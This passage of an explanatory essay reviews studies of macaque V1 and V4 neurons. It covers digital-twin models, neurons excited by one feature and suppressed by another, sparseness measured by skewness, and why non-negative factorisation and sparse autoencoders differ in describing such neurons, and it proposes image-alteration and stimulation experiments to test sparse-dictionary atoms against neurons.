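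To test the twins in the animal, the researchers chose the six best-predicted neurons in a session and synthesised images for them the same day. As controls, they searched 5,000 photographs for the seven crops that should drive each neuron most, and matched them to the synthesised image in size, position and contrast. The final analysis covered 55 neurons from one monkey. On average, the neurons responded more to their own synthesised images than to the controls or to images made for other neurons. This shows that single V4 neurons prefer complex patterns, at least among those the model predicts well.

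The researchers then synthesised images for the 889 neurons whose responses were predicted with a correlation above 0.3. The electrode entered the cortex roughly at right angles to its surface, so neurons from the same session lay above one another. People saw two sets of images, one from a single session and one from neurons in different sessions, and chose the set that looked more consistent. They picked the single-session set 73 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. By an automatic measure of similarity, however, only half the sessions were significantly more consistent than chance, even among those with the most neurons and the best predictions.

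The preferred images also fell into 17 groups, including eye-like shapes, grids, combs and fur. Images within each group were more alike than images from different groups, but dividing a continuous range into 17 parts would produce the same result. The researchers noticed that several groups resembled categories that Olah and colleagues had found among units in an early layer of InceptionV1.

That resemblance supports the claim that V4 and vision models contain some of the same kinds of feature. But the researchers judged it by eye. The V4 images were also synthesised using a ResNet-50 trained, like InceptionV1, on ImageNet, so some of the resemblance could come from the two networks rather than from V4. The test in the animal shows that the patterns drive the neurons, but it doesn't show that a digital twin built on a different network would have produced similar-looking patterns.

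The images also provide weak evidence against mixed selectivity. The researchers synthesised 50 images per neuron, each from different noise. If a neuron responded equally to two unrelated features, some of its images should show one and some the other. Instead, a neuron's images usually showed the same feature at different angles, sizes and positions. The evidence is weak because the researchers kept only images whose predicted response was at least 90 per cent of the neuron's highest, so they would have discarded images of a second feature that reached only 80 per cent.

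### Excited by one feature, suppressed by another

The images a neuron responds to least can be as informative as those it responds to most. Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, used digital twins of 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons to rank 1.2 million photographs. Many neurons fired steadily while the monkey looked at a grey screen. One feature raised their firing above this baseline and another lowered it. For example, a V4 neuron might respond strongly to one texture and fire below its baseline for another.

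For most of these neurons, the ten lowest-ranked images resembled one another about as much as the ten highest-ranked did. Simulations of the standard V1 cell types didn't reproduce this. A simulated simple cell's lowest-ranked images showed its preferred stripes with light and dark reversed, and a simulated complex cell's lowest-ranked images had nothing in common. Twins of neurons in three visual areas of the mouse gave results similar to those in the macaque.

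Most of this evidence comes from the twins, although Franke and colleagues also compared the twins' predictions with recorded responses to a small set of test photographs. For neurons with graded responses, the photograph predicted to drive the neuron least usually did produce a response below baseline. Franke and colleagues acknowledged to reviewers that their method doesn't completely equalise effective contrast, so contrast may explain some of the suppression. The twins predicted the responses of only about half of the recorded V4 neurons well enough for those neurons to be included.

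Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, tested the suppression directly. They used models of V4 neurons to choose the ten best and ten worst of 500,000 photographs for each neuron, then showed them to a macaque. For a typical neuron, the response to the best images was higher than 98.5 per cent of its responses to random photographs, while the response to the worst images was higher than only 5.5 per cent. The worst images also pushed firing below its level during the blank grey screen that followed, so they suppressed the neuron rather than merely failing to excite it.

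This makes it risky to name a neuron from its top images alone. When Gondur and colleagues asked people to predict how V4 neurons would respond, people relied on the suppressive images as well as the preferred ones, but they didn't do so for units in an artificial network.

### How sparse single neurons are

Both groups measured the skewness of each neuron's responses. Skewness is near zero if the responses are distributed symmetrically around the mean, and high if the neuron responds weakly to most images and strongly to a few. The table gives the medians that Gondur and colleagues report. To make them easier to interpret, I added a last column that shows how often a feature that is either on or off would have to be on to have the same skewness.

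| Neurons or units | Median skewness | Equivalent on-off feature is on in |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 1.17 | 25% of images |
| Macaque V4, their recordings | 0.87 | 30% |
| Macaque V4, another dataset | 0.41 | 40% |
| Macaque IT | 0.69 | 34% |
| ResNet-50, early layer | 0.99 | 28% |
| ResNet-50, middle layer | 2.06 | 14% |
| ResNet-50, late layer | 4.43 | 4% |

Many atoms in a sparse dictionary might be on in 1 per cent of images. A feature that is on that rarely has a skewness of 9.8, and typical cortical neurons are far less sparse by this measure. ResNet-50's units become sparser in deeper layers, but the recordings from V1, V4 and IT show no such trend.

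Noise may account for part of the difference between the cortex and the model. If a fraction r of the variance in a neuron's measured responses comes from the image and the rest is symmetric noise, the measured skewness is the true skewness multiplied by r^1.5. Noise would have to make up 44 per cent of the variance to reduce the skewness from 2.06 to 0.87, which is possible for some neurons, even after averaging over repeated showings. But Franke and colleagues calculated skewness from the twins' predictions, which don't contain this noise, and still found values below 2 for 315 of the 443 V1 neurons and 168 of the 205 V4 neurons. They chose 2 as a convenient cut-off on a continuous scale, so these neurons aren't a separate type.

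If each V1 cell's activity is the coefficient of one atom, as in Olshausen and Field's interpretation, these results are hard to explain, because a sparse code should leave most cells silent most of the time. They are easier to explain if atoms are directions across many neurons. For example, if a neuron takes part in 40 atoms, each active independently in 1 per cent of images, at least one of those atoms will be active in 33 per cent of images. The neuron's activity will then look fairly dense even though every atom is sparse. The measurements are consistent with this account, but also with a cortex that has no sparse atoms.

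### Dictionaries that can't be negative

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires both atoms and coefficients to be non-negative, while a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows negative values in its atoms. Two-sided neurons are therefore a problem for NMF but not for an SAE.

Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second for a plain image, 18 times for a curve and 4 times for a grid. An SAE can represent these responses with an offset of 10, a curve atom that adds 8 and a grid atom that subtracts 6. NMF can't subtract, so it needs a constant part of 4, a part that adds 6 for images without grids and a part that adds 8 for curves.

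| Image | Firing rate | SAE | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 10 | 4 + 6 |
| Curve | 18 | 10 + 8 | 4 + 6 + 8 |
| Grid | 4 | 10 − 6 | 4 |

The NMF part that represents "no grid" would be active in nearly every photograph, which defeats the purpose of a sparse code, and its top images would have little in common. NMF might instead leave out that part and reconstruct the neuron's responses badly. The same problem affects Khosla and colleagues' use of NMF on fMRI. A voxel can't contain a negative share of a population, but the population can be suppressed below its baseline, which NMF can't easily represent.

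If coefficients could also be negative, a single atom could stand for curves when its coefficient is positive and grids when it is negative. But this would work well only if curves and grids were opposites throughout the population. Gondur and colleagues found that a V4 neuron's preferred feature reveals little about its suppressive one, and Franke and colleagues saw no consistent opposition either. One neuron might be excited by curves and suppressed by grids, while another is excited by curves and suppressed by fur. Separate curve, grid and fur atoms could describe both neurons.

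Gondur and colleagues found further evidence for one-sided features when they predicted V4 responses from weighted sums of ResNet-50's units. The units' values after the ReLU predicted the responses better than the values before it, although the ReLU discards information. Gondur and colleagues suggest that a model unit and a neuron may share a preferred feature but not a suppressive one. A weighted sum of one-sided units can combine any excitatory feature with any suppressive one. This is a reason to match neurons with SAE coefficients after the ReLU, whereas Mao and colleagues used the values before it for voxels, but nobody has shown that SAE features behave like ResNet-50's units in this respect.

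Two-sided tuning also limits one-to-one matches. If a neuron's response is a − b, where a and b are independent one-sided features with equal variance, its correlation is 0.71 with a and −0.71 with b. Even if the dictionary contained both features exactly, each would look like a mediocre match. A search that keeps only the most positive correlation for each neuron would miss b.

### Explaining a neuron without a dictionary

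Researchers may not need an atom if they can describe how a single neuron's response follows from the image. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) compressed a 60-million-parameter model of macaque V4 into separate models for individual neurons, each about 5,000 times smaller.

An earlier version of the work, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), describes the procedure. The team trained a large model on recorded responses to about 78,000 images. They used it to predict responses to 12 million photographs, then trained a small network for each neuron on those predictions. They then removed filters that contributed little, stopping when accuracy began to fall. Training the small networks directly on the recordings failed because there was too little data.

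| Model | Explainable variance predicted, median | Convolutional filters |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of ResNet-50 features | 45% | |
| Large V4 model | 60% | about 150,000 |
| Compact model of one neuron | 55% | 164 (median) |

Cowley and colleagues then tested the compact models in monkeys. The photographs that the models ranked highest drove the neurons about 2.4 times as strongly as random photographs, and synthesised images drove them about 2.5 times as strongly. The models had predicted a larger advantage for the synthesised images, so they overestimated the responses to images unlike those they were trained on.

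The compact models used similar filters in their early layers and then combined them in different ways. Cowley and colleagues traced the steps that made one model respond to dots, which gave them a hypothesis about the circuit behind dot-selective neurons. They report that models of V1 and IT neurons can also be compressed greatly.

Researchers can therefore explain much of a single V4 neuron's behaviour without learning a dictionary. But 164 filters for one neuron is still a long explanation, and 200 neurons would need about 33,000, although many of the early filters would be similar. Each compact model also covers only one neuron, so it can't show whether a direction across several neurons has a clearer meaning than any one of them. A dictionary would be useful if a short list of shared atoms predicted the same neurons' responses about as well.

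### The same test for an atom

To test whether a neuron responds to an SAE atom, researchers could show the animal two images that differ in that atom alone. They would start with a photograph x and look for a slightly altered version x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

(zₐ(x′) − zₐ(x) − δ)² + α Σ (zⱼ(x′) − zⱼ(x))² + β‖x′ − x‖²

Here zₐ is the coefficient of the atom being tested, and the sum runs over all the other atoms j. The first term pushes zₐ to increase by δ, the second keeps the other coefficients close to their original values, and the third keeps the pixels similar. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

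The experiment also needs a rival atom that usually appears in the same photographs. If the chosen atom detects fur, the rival might detect animals' eyes. Researchers would make a second altered image that raises the rival by a comparable amount, with about the same change in the pixels. Three explanations of the neuron's earlier correlation with fur then predict different results:

| Altered image | Neuron responds to fur | Neuron responds to eyes | Neuron responds to any added detail |
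|---|---|---|---|
| More fur, same eyes | Rises | No change | Rises |
| More eyes, same fur | No change | Rises | Rises |

Experimenters should choose the neuron, both atoms and the predicted changes before recording responses, and repeat the test on many photographs. For a two-sided neuron, they should also test an atom expected to lower its firing.

The test wouldn't take long. Suppose the expected change is 2 spikes and the neuron's spike count varies from showing to showing with a standard deviation of 5. With 100 showings of each image, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 spikes, so a change of 2 should usually be detectable. The original and the two altered versions would need 300 showings. V4 experiments can show 15 images in a trial of about two seconds, so this would take 20 trials.

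No published experiment seems to have run this test on an SAE atom in visual cortex. Cowley and colleagues came closest. They made two slightly altered versions of a photograph, one to raise a compact model's prediction of a V4 neuron's response and one to lower it. The average change per pixel was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three images looked alike to people, but the neurons' responses changed strongly in the predicted directions. So small, controlled image changes can work in the cortex, but Cowley and colleagues targeted the model's whole prediction for a neuron rather than a single feature, and they did not test a rival feature.

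An SAE atom might be harder to test because, unlike the models Cowley and colleagues used, an ordinary vision model is not fitted to the neurons being tested. It can respond to tiny pixel changes that have no effect on the brain. If the neuron did not respond to the extra "fur", the atom might have no counterpart in the cortex, or the alteration might have changed the model's response without adding anything that looks like fur. Researchers could reduce this problem by using a model trained to resist such changes and by checking that people can see the difference. Atoms also overlap, so it may be impossible to change one without disturbing others. The second term in the formula would show how far the images fell short of changing only one atom.

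### Stimulating the neurons directly

Researchers can also activate neurons directly with electric current or light instead of showing an image. Current from an electrode affects many nearby cells regardless of their tuning. Light can target chosen cells if they have been made to produce a light-sensitive protein.

Stimulating neurons could show whether a pattern of activity across them affects what the animal perceives or does, whereas the experiments with images test whether a feature drives the neurons. Suppose an atom learned from recordings has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two neurons and zero on the rest. Researchers could stimulate those two in that proportion and see whether the animal behaved as if it had seen the feature. As a control, they could apply the same total stimulation to other neurons, or to the same two in a different proportion. If an atom had negative weights, they would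 also have to suppress some neurons while exciting others.

Researchers would first have to translate an atom from a vision model into a pattern across the recorded neurons, and any error in that translation would weaken the test. No published study seems to have stimulated visual cortex with current or light to test an atom from a sparse dictionary.
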